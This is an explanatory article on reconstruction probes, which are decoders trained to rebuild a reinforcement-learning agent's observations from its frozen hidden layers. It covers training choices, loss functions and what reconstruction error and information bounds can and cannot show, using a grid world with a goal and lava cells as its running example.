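# Reconstruction probes in reinforcement learning: reading what an agent perceives and prioritises from its hidden layers

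## What a reconstruction probe is and what it is meant to show

A reconstruction probe is a neural network that reconstructs another network's input from that network's internal activity. In reinforcement learning, the network under study belongs to an agent, a program that learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. Researchers record the numbers that one of a trained agent's inner layers produces while the agent acts, then train a separate network, the decoder, to turn those numbers back into the image or map the agent received. Where the reconstruction is sharp, the layer usually still carries the detail. A blur is harder to interpret, because either the layer has lost the detail or the decoder has failed to recover it.

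The method turns thousands of numbers into pictures. Researchers use it to infer what an agent perceives, in the narrow sense of which information about a scene reaches a given layer. The pictures might also show whether an agent's processing favours the things it seeks or the things it should avoid. Decoders of this kind were in common use in 2026, but no large study appears to have used them to compare goals with hazards.

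### Agents, rewards and hidden layers

At each time step an agent receives an observation, such as a video frame or a grid of cell types, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number that may be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the sum of rewards from now on, with distant rewards counting for less:

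Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds about 0.73 to the return. The value of a state is the average return the agent would get if it started there and followed its policy.

Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The two often share their early layers. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) describes a typical network for Atari video games. The network takes in four greyscale frames, and an encoder converts them into 3,136 numbers. One branch uses those numbers for the policy and another uses them for the value. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and the numbers they put out for a given input are called hidden activations.

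A single observation often leaves out important information, such as the speed of a ball or the position of an object that has passed out of view. Two remedies are to stack several frames or to use a recurrent network, which passes a set of activations, called its recurrent state, from one time step to the next. A decoder attached to the recurrent state may therefore reconstruct things that are absent from the current observation.

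### A room with a goal and lava

An example environment is a room of eight by eight cells, seen from above. One cell is the goal, which gives a reward of +1, and several cells hold lava, which gives a reward of −1. Entering the goal or lava ends the episode. Walls block movement. The remaining floor tiles come in two colours, which have no effect on the task. Each episode has a new random layout, and the agent observes the whole room as a small colour image.

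*Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (Hlynsson, 2021) used a similar room of five by seven tiles, where the agent had to get past a field of lava to reach a green goal tile. The agent observed only part of the room, and stepping into lava ended the episode with a reward of zero. The difference in reward matters for any study of hazards because with a reward of zero the agent loses only its chance at the goal, whereas a reward of −1 gives the critic something specific to predict about lava.

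Suppose now that a decoder reconstructs the scene from the last hidden layer of a skilled agent. In the reconstruction, the goal is sharp, the lava is blurred and the floor is a uniform average of its two colours. This could mean that the agent has learned to ignore decoration and prioritises rewards over dangers, but whether it does depends first on how the agent and the decoder were trained.

### Probes and training losses

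Let oₜ be the observation at time t, hₜ the activations of the chosen layer, and D the decoder. The researcher freezes all the agent's weights and collects many pairs of oₜ and hₜ. Training then adjusts only the decoder's weights to minimise the average of ‖oₜ − D(hₜ)‖², the squared difference between the true observation and the decoder's reconstruction. Nothing from the decoder feeds back into the agent, so the agent acts exactly as it would without the probe.

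Suau, He and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, followed this procedure with an agent that controlled traffic lights at a crossing. Once the policy was trained, they collected images and hidden activations and trained a decoder on them. The decoder had to reconstruct the full screen, including stretches of road outside the agent's view, and did so fairly well.

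Decoders also have a different role in reinforcement learning, which is to help train the agent itself. The literature confusingly calls both kinds "auxiliary decoders". In training, the reconstruction error adjusts the agent's own encoder, so the encoder learns to keep whatever the decoder needs. This helps because reward alone provides little information for learning to process images. Yarats, Zhang and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* that a standard algorithm scored 33 on a simulated walking task when it learned from images, against 974 when it received the positions and speeds of the body's parts directly. Their own agent, SAC+AE (also written SAC-AE), compresses three stacked colour frames into 50 numbers. Its encoder learns from both the critic's error in predicting future reward and the decoder's error in reconstructing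 the frames. With the decoder, the agent matched the strongest methods of the time.

Dreamer, a family of agents that learn inside a model of their environment, also relies on reconstruction. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) train a world model to predict the outcomes of actions, and an actor and a critic learn from its internal representations. A decoder shapes those representations by reconstructing the inputs. On 14 tasks, the team blocked each learning signal in turn from reaching the representations, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports the same dependence in an earlier version, where blocking the signal from image reconstruction lowered the score on 51 games, raised it on 3 and left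 1 unchanged.

A sharp reconstruction from such an agent is weak evidence about its priorities, because the designers trained the encoder to make sharp reconstructions possible. In the grid world, every wrongly coloured floor tile would add to the training error, so training would push the encoder to keep the floor pattern even though it never affects reward. Hauri and Zenke (2026) argue in *Dreamer-CDP* that a drawback of reconstruction is that it can make representations sensitive to details irrelevant to the task. Their variant of Dreamer doesn't use reconstruction and matches the original on Crafter, a survival game. Freezing a Dreamer agent and attaching a new decoder would give a genuine probe, but the original decoder would already have influenced what the encoder keeps.

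Two other uses of decoders resemble probes but are not probes. Hlynsson trained an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder that learn together to compress and restore images) on 4,130 frames from a randomly moving agent in the lava room. The encoder's 32 output numbers then served as the input to a learning agent. The restored images were quite accurate, but they show what the autoencoder kept before any reward was involved. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is even further from a probe because its procedure does not use the agents' activations at all. For each of five agents, it trains a new autoencoder on the frames that the agent collected, then treats sharp results as a sign of strong internal representations. Blurry results could just mean that an agent visited scenes that are harder to compress.

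### Origins in image recognition

The method comes from research on networks that classify photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, wanted to know how far one can rebuild an image from the code that a network computes for it. They trained no decoder. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels of an image x until its code Φ(x) came close to the code Φ(x₀) of the original, by minimising

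‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

where R penalises images that look unnatural and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Several layers turned out to hold almost photographic information. The search could also end in visibly different images with practically the same code, and the differences between them show what the network ignores.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained decoder, which others had tried with older networks. They kept the image classifier AlexNet fixed and trained one decoder for each layer. Such a decoder tends to produce the average of all images that could have led to the given activations, so its output is blurry where the activations don't determine the details. The decoders recovered colours and the rough positions of objects even from the final class probabilities, although a classifier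 has no obvious need to keep that information there.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also tested how much the reconstructions depend on keeping AlexNet fixed. They let training change AlexNet as well as the decoder, so that the two formed an autoencoder, and reconstruction errors from the higher layers fell steeply. They took the difference in error as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet had lost because it was trained to classify images rather than reconstruct them. For agents, the same comparison distinguishes the information a layer could hold from the information it holds after training on reward.

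The word "probe" comes from a separate source, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a simple linear classifier to each layer of a network and found that the classes became easier to separate in deeper layers. A classifier probe tests for one thing that the researcher has named in advance. *CORA* (2026), a work on agent memory, describes probing with a separate network as common practice and mentions one probe that redrew the full layout of a maze. Its own probe is a single-layer linear classifier, which predicts from an agent's final hidden state whether the target object was a ball or a key. The probe was right 98.8% of the time for the proposed memory and 80.2% for a rival design. A reconstruction probe doesn't need the researcher to list objects in advance, but someone must then decide how accurately an object has to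 be redrawn to count as reconstructed.

### From recoverable to used

A reader may want to draw any of four conclusions from a reconstruction, and each needs its own evidence. From weakest to strongest, they are that the information is recoverable, that it is easy to recover, that training favoured it, and that the agent uses it.

Information is recoverable if some decoder can extract it from the activations. If a decoder places the lava in the correct cells for layouts outside its training data, the lava's position is recoverable from that layer, provided the decoder could not have inferred it from patterns common to the rooms. A decoder's failure is much weaker evidence that the position is not recoverable, since a larger decoder or one trained on more data might succeed.

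How easily a probe can recover information depends on how the layer encodes it. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) show this in *Sensorimotor World Models*, though with world models trained without reward rather than with agents. They froze several encoders and trained linear probes and small two-layer networks to predict physical quantities from them. For one encoder, the linear probe explained 0.647 of the variation in the joint angles of a simulated arm, while the two-layer probe explained 0.962, so much of the information about the angles was present but not linearly recoverable. Claims about ease of recovery therefore need to specify the decoder, and comparisons between agents need to hold it constant. Using a linear readout for both, Yarats and colleagues could recover the state of a simulated running body far more easily from SAC+AE than from an agent trained without reconstruction.

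To show that training favoured some information, a researcher has to compare networks. A goal cell may look sharp in a reconstruction because of the network's architecture, or because its bright colour survives almost any processing. The basic check is an untrained-network control, which applies the same probe to a copy of the agent with random weights. Such a copy can still preserve a good deal of information about its input. The Atari agents in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* learn to play using an encoder whose random starting weights never change. Any information a decoder recovered from that encoder would therefore not be a result of training the agent.

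Ivashkov and colleagues make a more direct comparison. They trained encoders on images of a triangle that moved and turned, varying which of these changes the available actions controlled, then froze each encoder and trained a decoder. When actions controlled both position and rotation, the decoder produced a sharp triangle. When the rotation was random, it produced a blob, the average over all orientations. The object was the same in both cases, which suggests that training caused the difference. In the grid-world example, information about lava is prioritised only if training has made a layer keep it, or keep it in a form that is easier to decode, at the expense of other information.

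An agent uses a piece of information if removing or altering it inside the network changes what the agent does. A probe alone cannot establish this, because the decoder is not part of the path from observation to action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles, uses probing as only the first step of its analysis. It also includes a comparison to check whether the probes find the agent's plans or learn to work them out themselves. In the grid world, the test would be to alter the activations so that the decoded lava moves to another cell, then see whether the agent changes its route.

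Evidence that an agent uses a feature also does not show that training favoured that feature. The Atari agents with random encoders, for example, choose their actions from features that training did not shape.

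## Building and training the decoder

Training a reconstruction probe is ordinary supervised learning. Most of the difficulty lies in the choices around the training loop, because the data, the layer, the decoder and the loss all affect the reconstructions. In outline, the procedure is:

```
freeze the agent's weights
for each episode, on a newly generated level:
    for each time step:
        run the agent on observation o
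        store (episode, o, activations h of each chosen layer)
        take an action     # the agent's own, random or scripted
split the episodes into training, validation and test sets
for each chosen layer:
    create a new decoder D
    repeat until the validation error stops falling:
        draw a batch of pairs (h, o) from the training episodes
        adjust the weights of D to reduce the error of D(h) against o
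    measure the error of D on the test episodes
repeat everything with random weights in the agent
```

Two details are easy to get wrong when collecting the decoder's training data. Some networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages. These averages can keep changing after the weights are frozen, so the researcher must fix them too. The stored observation must also be exactly what the agent processed, after any cropping, stacking or conversion to greyscale. Storage is rarely a problem for a small agent. At four bytes per number, a layer of 256 units takes 1,024 bytes per time step, so a million steps take about one gigabyte.

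### Whose behaviour supplies the data

The simplest way to collect training data is to let the agent act for itself, so that the activations match those in normal use. But a skilled agent encounters a narrow range of situations. In the lava room it walks straight to the goal, so almost every episode ends with the goal close by, and views of lava directly ahead are rare. The decoder therefore trains on many more examples of nearby goals than of nearby lava, and this alone could make the lava blurry in its reconstructions.

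Data from agents of different skill can widen the coverage. For *DMC-VB*, Ortiz, Dedieu and colleagues (2024) recorded simulated bodies that walk and run, with a million steps per task at each of four skill levels. At the random level, agents pick actions by chance. The mixed level combines eight stages of training that earn up to half of the final reward, the medium level uses a stage that earns half, and the expert level uses the first stage to earn 95%. They stopped there because further training made behaviour less varied.

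Random behaviour also leaves gaps in the data, because an agent that moves at random in the lava room will often step into lava within a few moves, ending the episode, and will seldom reach a distant goal. Researchers can fill these gaps with scripted visits, either starting episodes beside the lava or having a script walk the agent along its edge, while the agent's network still processes every observation. The decoder can then train on equal numbers of goals and lava cells at each distance. However, the agent may have little experience of such positions, so its activations there partly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar scenes. The problem is worse for a recurrent agent, because its recurrent state builds up over a history that its own policy would not have produced. It therefore makes sense to report results on scripted data separately from results on the agent's own behaviour.

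Correlations in the data can also make a probe's results misleading. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed world models that learn without reward from simple games, including Pong. If the bat usually follows the ball, a probe can work out the bat's position from the ball's, so the bat will appear to be encoded even when it isn't. The researchers randomised the starting positions and actions to weaken such correlations. A lava room needs the same care if, for example, its level generator tends to put lava between the start and the goal.

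Training and test data should be split by episode rather than by frame. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so splitting frames at random would put near copies of the training images in the test set. Ivashkov and colleagues assigned whole episodes, with 90% for training and 10% for validation. Splitting by episode is still too weak if the same few levels recur, because a decoder could memorise their layouts and need only a small clue to identify the right one. The test levels should therefore be new to the decoder. They should also be new to the agent if the aim is to learn whether its encoding carries over to unfamiliar places, but should come from its own training if the aim is to learn what it encodes in familiar ones.

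### Choosing a layer and a decoder

Early layers of an image-processing network usually keep the spatial arrangement of the input. The last shared layer holds the information still available to both the actor and the critic. After the network splits into two branches, a layer in each branch needs its own decoder.

The size of a layer limits what it can hold. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) applied reconstruction probes to networks that encode photographs. One of these encoders turns a 224 × 224 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel, into a 14 × 14 × 768 block of activations. Both contain 150,528 numbers, so the encoder does not obviously have to discard anything. The encoder of Ortiz and colleagues compresses 36,864 numbers into 64, so some loss of detail is almost inevitable.

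The researcher must also decide whether to rescale the activations. Allakhverdov and colleagues scaled the activation vector at each image position to a length of one, which reduced the influence of extreme values. This also removed any information carried only by the vector's length, so their decoder cannot show whether the encoder used length to represent something.

The simplest decoder is linear, with each output a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. A multilayer decoder adds hidden layers and can recover information that a linear one misses, as with the joint angles of the simulated arm. Karmann and colleagues used a network of six layers with 128 units each for their main analysis because they wanted to know whether information was present rather than how accessible it was. In a game where a dinosaur jumps over cacti, their linear probe had an error of 0.416 for the cactus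 and their six-layer probe had an error of 0.011, using the same model's activations. On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average. These probes predicted coordinates, but the same choice arises when reconstructing images. A decoder with more capacity can also learn more about what scenes usually look like, which introduces other errors.

Decoders that reconstruct images usually use transposed convolutions. An ordinary convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A transposed convolution does the reverse, spreading each input number over a small patch of the output and adding up the patches where they overlap. With a stride of 2, neighbouring patches start two pixels apart, which doubles the width and height.

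The decoder in *DMC-VB* is typical. It roughly reverses the encoder, which takes three stacked colour frames of 64 × 64 pixels. The parameter counts below follow from the layer sizes and include one constant, or bias, for each output unit or channel.

| Decoder layer | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the frozen encoder | 64 | none |
| Fully connected layer, reshaped into a block | 16 × 16 × 256 | 4,259,840 |
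| 3 × 3 transposed convolution, stride 1 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 295,040 |
| 3 × 3 transposed convolution, stride 1 | 16 × 16 × 64 | 73,792 |
| 3 × 3 transposed convolution, stride 2 | 32 × 32 × 32 | 18,464 |
| 3 × 3 transposed convolution, stride 2 | 64 × 64 × 9 | 2,601 |

The nine output channels are the three colour values of each of the three frames. Every convolution except the last is followed by a GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. The last convolution has no such function after it, so the outputs can take any value.

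The convolutional decoder has about 4.65 million parameters, 92% of them in the first layer, which expands 64 numbers into 65,536. A linear decoder for the same task would have about 2.4 million. The convolutional decoder gains less from its size than from its non-linear steps and from filters that apply the same weights at every position.

Ortiz and colleagues trained this decoder on several frozen encoders that had learned without reward, for example by imitating recorded actions. They also trained a second decoder, with two hidden layers of 256 units, to predict the body's state, such as the speeds of its joints. Using both kinds of decoder is useful for agents too, because state variables cover only what the researcher considers important, while pixels include everything visible.

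Allakhverdov and colleagues used a different decoder design for their larger encoders. It has four transformer blocks, in which each image position can draw on information from all the others, followed by layers that restore the full resolution. They trained the decoder on 115,000 photographs, kept 4,000 for validation, and used the same design for each encoder so that they could compare the results.

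### Choosing a loss

Squared error is the standard loss for pixels, and a short calculation shows why it leads decoders to output averages. Suppose that a pixel is bright (1) with probability p and dark (0) otherwise, and that the activations give no further clue. If the decoder outputs c, its expected error is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p. For a pixel that is equally likely to be bright or dark, the best output is a grey of 0.5, with an expected error of 0.25. Committing to either bright or dark would give 0.5.

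Perceptual losses penalise blur. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026), a study of world models for robots, trains its image decoder with

‖ô − o‖² + λ₁ LPIPS(ô, o) + λ₂ (1 − MS-SSIM(ô, o))

where o is the true image, ô is the reconstruction, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. LPIPS measures how differently the two images activate a network already trained on photographs. MS-SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure at several resolutions, and equals 1 for identical images. The added terms favour crisp edges and realistic textures, so the pictures are easier to recognise. For a probe this is a mixed blessing. If a layer holds only the rough position of the lava, a decoder with a perceptual loss may draw a sharp edge in one plausible place, and the blur that would have revealed the uncertainty disappears. Plain squared error is the safer default when the aim is to find out what a layer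 contains.

When the observation is a grid of symbols, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which treats each cell as a separate classification problem. Squared error makes little sense here because symbols such as "wall", "lava" and "goal" are categories, not points on a numeric scale.

### A decoder for the lava room

Take a version of the lava room in which the agent receives a 7 × 7 grid of cell types instead of an image. Each cell is floor, wall, goal or lava, and the layer under study has 256 units. The decoder must output four scores for each of the 49 cells, a block of 7 × 7 × 4, or 196 numbers. A softmax function turns the four scores of a cell, z₁ to z₄, into probabilities that add up to 1:

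pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄))

The loss for one observation is the average over cells of the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder gave to the true type:

L = −(1/49) Σᵢ ln pᵢ(cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the true type of cell i. A lava cell to which the decoder gives a 70% probability of lava adds 0.36 to the sum. At 10% it adds 2.30, and equal probabilities for all four types would add 1.39. The output also keeps uncertainty readable. Where an image decoder might paint a muddy mixture of red lava and green goal, this one would report, say, 50% lava and 50% goal.

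A linear decoder needs 256 × 196 weights and 196 biases, or 50,372 parameters. Adding one hidden layer of 256 units raises the total to 116,164. For an earlier convolutional layer with a 7 × 7 × 32 output, a linear decoder that connects all 1,568 activations to all the outputs has 307,524 parameters. A linear decoder that predicts each cell from only the 32 activations at its position, using the same weights for every cell, has 132. The small decoder tests whether the layer stores each cell's type at that cell's position, while the large one can also find information stored at other positions. Decoders for different layers differ in capacity even when they follow the same design, which complicates comparisons between layers.

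Rare cell types contribute little to the decoder's loss. If a view contains one goal cell, four lava cells and 44 floor and wall cells, the goal accounts for only 1/49 of the loss, so a decoder with limited capacity may do best by concentrating on walls. The researcher can give rare types more weight, but the decoder will then tend to overpredict them, and its probabilities will no longer match how often each type occurs. Any such weights should at least be the same for every layer and agent being compared.

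### Training the decoder afterwards, alongside or together with the agent

Most probes follow the order of the pseudocode and train the decoder after the agent has finished training. In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used this method on three agents that navigate rooms in first person. Their own agent, NE-Dreamer, learns to predict the encoding of the next frame instead of reconstructing pixels, so it has no decoder. The standard Dreamer has one, but they compared the agents using decoders trained afterwards on the frozen activations. They used the reconstructions to check whether the agents' internal states retained information about objects over time.

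An undertrained decoder also produces blurry reconstructions. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) shows reconstructions of a single held-out frame at several points during decoder training, and they become steadily more accurate. The encoder was frozen, so the activations never changed and the early blur came entirely from the decoder. Plotting the validation error until it levels off is an easy way to rule out undertraining, though the error can also level off because the decoder is too small.

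A decoder can instead train at the same time as the agent, behind a stop-gradient, which passes the agent's activations to the decoder but blocks the decoder's gradients from reaching the agent. The agent therefore learns just as it would without the probe. The decoder minimises ‖o − D(sg(h))‖², where sg is the stop-gradient. The image decoder in *Reconstruction or Semantics?* trains this way.

Training the decoder alongside the model records how the activations change. Karmann and colleagues did this with a world model of the dinosaur game. The probe's error for the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then rose to 1.0 by 20,000 steps and stayed there. The model had encoded the dinosaur and then lost it, which did not show in the model's training loss. With a probe trained only on the finished model, they could have seen that the dinosaur was missing, but not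 that it had once been present. However, a decoder trained alongside the model has to keep adjusting to changing activations, so a temporary rise in error may mean only that the decoder has fallen behind. Karmann and colleagues used new probes on frozen weights for their main comparison. Saving copies of an agent during training and probing each one gives a cleaner history, but takes more compute and storage.

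Without the stop-gradient, the decoder becomes part of the agent's training. An early example is the interpretable deep Q-network in Annasamy and Sycara's *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018). A deep Q-network estimates the return from each available action. Theirs first compressed the game screen into 256 numbers, and a decoder reconstructed the screen from them. The squared reconstruction error was one of four losses that trained the whole network, with a weight of 0.05. On the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, raising the weight to 0.5 or 5 improved the reconstructions but reduced the score to 3,245 and 3,013 respectively. Annasamy and Sycara put the drop at about 45%. Improving the reconstructions therefore worsened the behaviour they were supposed to explain, a conflict that a stop-gradient avoids.

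### Searching for an input and generating an image

Mahendran and Vedaldi's method of adjusting an image until it produces the target activations is an alternative to a trained decoder. It needs no training set, but each image requires its own search, and Allakhverdov and colleagues consider the method too slow for real-time analysis. It also suits grids of symbols poorly, because a gradual search would have to pass through cells that are, say, 60% lava and 40% floor, which the agent never saw in training.

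Generative decoders rely more heavily on what they have learned about images in general. One kind is the variational autoencoder, which learns to produce images from codes that follow a simple probability distribution. *Act to See, See to Act* (2025) trains a small one on the encoder outputs of a robot's policy, freezes it, and uses it to show what happens when the policy repeatedly adjusts those outputs in line with its intended action. Over five adjustments, the gripper in the decoded images moved gradually towards its actual future position, while the background stayed the same. However, the decoder was trained only on unadjusted outputs, so these images depend on how well it handles activations outside its training data. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that a decoder can produce implausible images from such activations.

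Annasamy and Sycara faced the same problem when they compared decoders. Their network stored 20 learned reference points, called keys, for each action, and each key stood for a particular expected return. They decoded the keys into images, although the decoder had never trained on them. For *Ms. Pac-Man*, the images showed yellow blobs in different places, which they interpreted as remembered positions of the player's character. To test this, they chose actions by comparing the current screen with the decoded images, and counted how often these actions matched the agent's. With an ordinary autoencoder, they matched 31% of the time, against about 11% for random choice among nine actions. A variational autoencoder reached 30% without the penalty that keeps its codes close to a simple distribution. With a small penalty, the images contained almost no objects and the figure fell to 17%. A deeper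 variational decoder drew slightly clearer shapes of the character and the ghosts, but reached only 24%.

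## What reconstruction error measures

A probe's reconstruction error depends on how much of the scene the layer has lost, how good the decoder is, and how much the scenes varied. The error can therefore be low even when the layer has dropped the object the researcher cares about. Extending the earlier single-pixel calculation to whole scenes makes these three factors easier to separate.

### The average of all compatible scenes

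Different observations can produce the same activations. Let m(h) be the average of all observations that produce the activations h, with common observations counting for more. For any decoder output D(h), the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[‖o − D(h)‖² | h] = E[‖o − m(h)‖² | h] + ‖m(h) − D(h)‖²

This follows from writing o − D(h) as (o − m(h)) + (m(h) − D(h)) and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because o − m(h) averages to zero over the scenes that share these activations. The first squared term averages to the variance among those scenes, which no decoder can reduce. The second is zero only if the decoder outputs m(h). The best decoder therefore produces the average of those scenes, and its error is the variance that the activations leave unexplained. The result is standard in statistics, and *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems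 solvers* (2026) uses it as the starting point for a theory of networks that restore damaged images.

A real decoder's error is the sum of the variance the layer leaves unexplained and the error the decoder adds, and the researcher sees only the sum. An error of 0.03 per pixel could come from an unexplained variance of 0.03 and a perfect decoder, or from an unexplained variance of 0.01 and a decoder that adds 0.02. The measured error is therefore an upper limit on what the layer has lost.

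Suppose the activations show that exactly one of two cells holds lava, with each equally likely. If lava counts as 1 and floor as 0, the best output under squared error is 0.5 in both cells. The reconstruction then shows half-strength lava in both, a scene that never occurs. Its squared error, summed over the two cells, is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A decoder that drew solid lava in one of the cells at random would have an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average.

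The sharp picture has exactly twice the error of the blurry one. This holds in general because a random draw from the compatible scenes varies around their average as much as the true scene does, and the two variances add. *A machine-learned probability distribution in the phase space of turbulent channel flow* (2026) describes the same trade-off in reconstructing fluid motion, where the average has the lowest error but need not look like real turbulence.

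Uncertain objects are reconstructed differently under other losses. Absolute error, for example, favours the median rather than the average. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, note that this reduces the blur in predicted video frames but does not remove it. Absolute error can be worse for hazards, because if a cell has a 30% chance of holding lava, the median is 0 and the lava disappears from the reconstruction.

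Squared error can also make a hazard practically invisible in the decoded picture. If a layer encodes that one of 25 floor cells contains lava, but not which one, the best decoder gives every cell a value of 0.04, which is too faint to notice. Summing the decoded lava values over all 25 cells would still show whether the room has lava, since the total is 1 with lava and 0 without.

### Cross-entropy and mutual information

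For grids of symbols, the cross-entropy loss has a direct link to information theory. The mutual information between observation and activations is

I(o; h) = H(o) − H(o | h)

where the entropy H(o) measures the uncertainty about the observation before seeing the activations, and H(o | h) measures what remains afterwards. Let q(o | h) be the probability that the decoder gives to the true observation. Its average loss is

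L = E[−ln q(o | h)] = H(o | h) + E[KL(p(o | h) ‖ q(o | h))]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the decoder's probabilities q are from the true ones p. It is never negative, so L is at least H(o | h), and therefore

I(o; h) ≥ H(o) − L

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) reviews this bound and credits it to Barber and Agakov. The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities match the true ones.

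Suppose, for example, that a single lava cell is equally likely to be in any of 16 places and that nothing else in the room varies. The entropy is 4 bits. A decoder that always narrows the lava down to two equally likely cells has a loss of 1 bit, so the layer holds at least 3 bits about the lava's position. The grid decoder described earlier gives each cell a separate probability, so it can't represent that exactly one of the two cells holds lava. It would assign each of them a 50% chance of lava and incur a loss of 1 bit for each, which lowers the bound to 2 bits. For the bound to hold, the researcher must add up the losses of all cells rather than average them.

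A researcher who wrote the level generator can often calculate H(o), but for camera images it is usually unknown. Poole and colleagues point out that one can still compare how much information two variables carry about the same data, since H(o) is the same for both. For two layers of an agent, however, the comparison is between lower bounds on that information, so one layer may score higher only because its encoding suits the decoder better.

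Squared error fits the same scheme if the decoder's output for each pixel is treated as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. The negative logarithm of the probability is then the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, use this link to justify training cooperating agents with a decoder. Each agent condenses its history into a small set of "concepts", from which the decoder reconstructs the agent's own observation. Reducing the error raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the concepts and the observation. The researchers hope that this will preserve what matters for the task, but the bound does not give relevant details more weight.

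### Information that a limited decoder can use

Mutual information does not depend on how hard the information is to extract. A layer with hundreds of units may produce slightly different activations for every observation. Such a layer retains everything in principle, as invertible networks do by design, and a perfect decoder would have no error. Blurry reconstructions from it reflect what one particular decoder could learn from limited data.

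Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that includes the decoder's limits. They give the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Their measure, V-information, starts from a set V of permitted predictors. For a probe, V is the set of decoders that the researcher allows, and

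I_V(h → o) = H_V(o) − H_V(o | h)

Here H_V(o | h) is the lowest cross-entropy that a decoder in V can reach using the activations, and H_V(o) is the lowest that a decoder in V can reach without them. If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information.

Processing can never add mutual information, but it can add V-information, just as decrypting a message makes it usable. In an agent without memory, each layer computes its activations from the previous layer, so a later layer can't hold more information about the observation than an earlier one. If a linear decoder still reconstructs the lava better from the later layer, the agent's processing has made the lava's position easier to extract.

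*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026), a study of object memory, shows how much the choice of decoder can matter. It probed a world model that keeps a map of a room in which six coloured blocks slide about. The model watched 70 frames, then had to keep track of the blocks for another 70 steps without seeing any more. One probe was linear, with 1,282 parameters, and looked at one map cell at a time. The other was a convolutional network that could use the whole map and had about seven million parameters for each block colour. Both had to identify the exact cell that held a block, rather than redraw the scene.

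From the same frozen memory, the small probe found 95.7% of the blocks within the camera's field of view and the large probe found 96.5%. For blocks outside it, the figures were 66.1% and 88.6%. A researcher with only the small probe might have concluded that the memory no longer held a third of these blocks. McMillen and Yilmaz infer that the large probe computes part of the position itself. They also note that the probes differ in both reach and capacity, so the comparison does not show which of these caused the improvement.

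V-information also has a version for single examples, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) credits to Ethayarajh and colleagues. Unlike the average, it can be negative, which means the decoder would have done better on that example by ignoring the activations. If each of 16 cells is equally likely to hold the lava and the decoder gives the true cell a probability of 1%, the frame's score is ln(0.01 / 0.0625), or about −1.83 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). These scores can help researchers find the frames in which a probe confidently puts the lava in the wrong place.

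### Two ways that a low error can mislead

Small objects contribute little to an error averaged over pixels. Suppose a hazard covers 3 × 3 pixels of a 64 × 64 greyscale frame and differs from the floor by 1, the full range of brightness. A decoder that draws floor in its place makes a squared error of 1 on nine of the 4,096 pixels, which adds 9/4,096, or about 0.0022, to the mean squared error.

Now suppose the background flickers at random, with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel. A decoder that draws the hazard perfectly but smooths out the flicker has an error of 0.05² = 0.0025. This is higher than the error of a decoder that reproduces every flicker but leaves out the hazard.

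The same problem affects agents that learn by reconstruction. *TaskSense* (2026) argues that preserving the whole scene is inefficient when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the image. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) removes the decoder. In small-scale experiments, its method matched Dreamer in plain scenes and did substantially better in scenes with distractors or video backgrounds. *StarWM* (2026) keeps reconstruction but directs it towards relevant regions with a learned 8 × 8 attention grid, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. On a 64 × 64 frame, each cell would cover 64 pixels, about seven times the area of the hazard above.

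Rare objects cause a different problem, because a decoder can have a low error on them without receiving any information about them. If an object is present with probability p, and the target is 1 when it is present and 0 when it isn't, the target's variance is p(1 − p). For a hazard that is present 2% of the time, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which is also the mean squared error of a decoder that outputs 0.02 every time.

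A goal that is present half the time has a variance of 0.25. If the decoder recovers 60% of that variance, its error is 0.10, about five times the error for the hazard, even though it recovers none of the hazard's variance. Comparing the raw errors would therefore wrongly suggest that the layer represents the hazard better than the goal.

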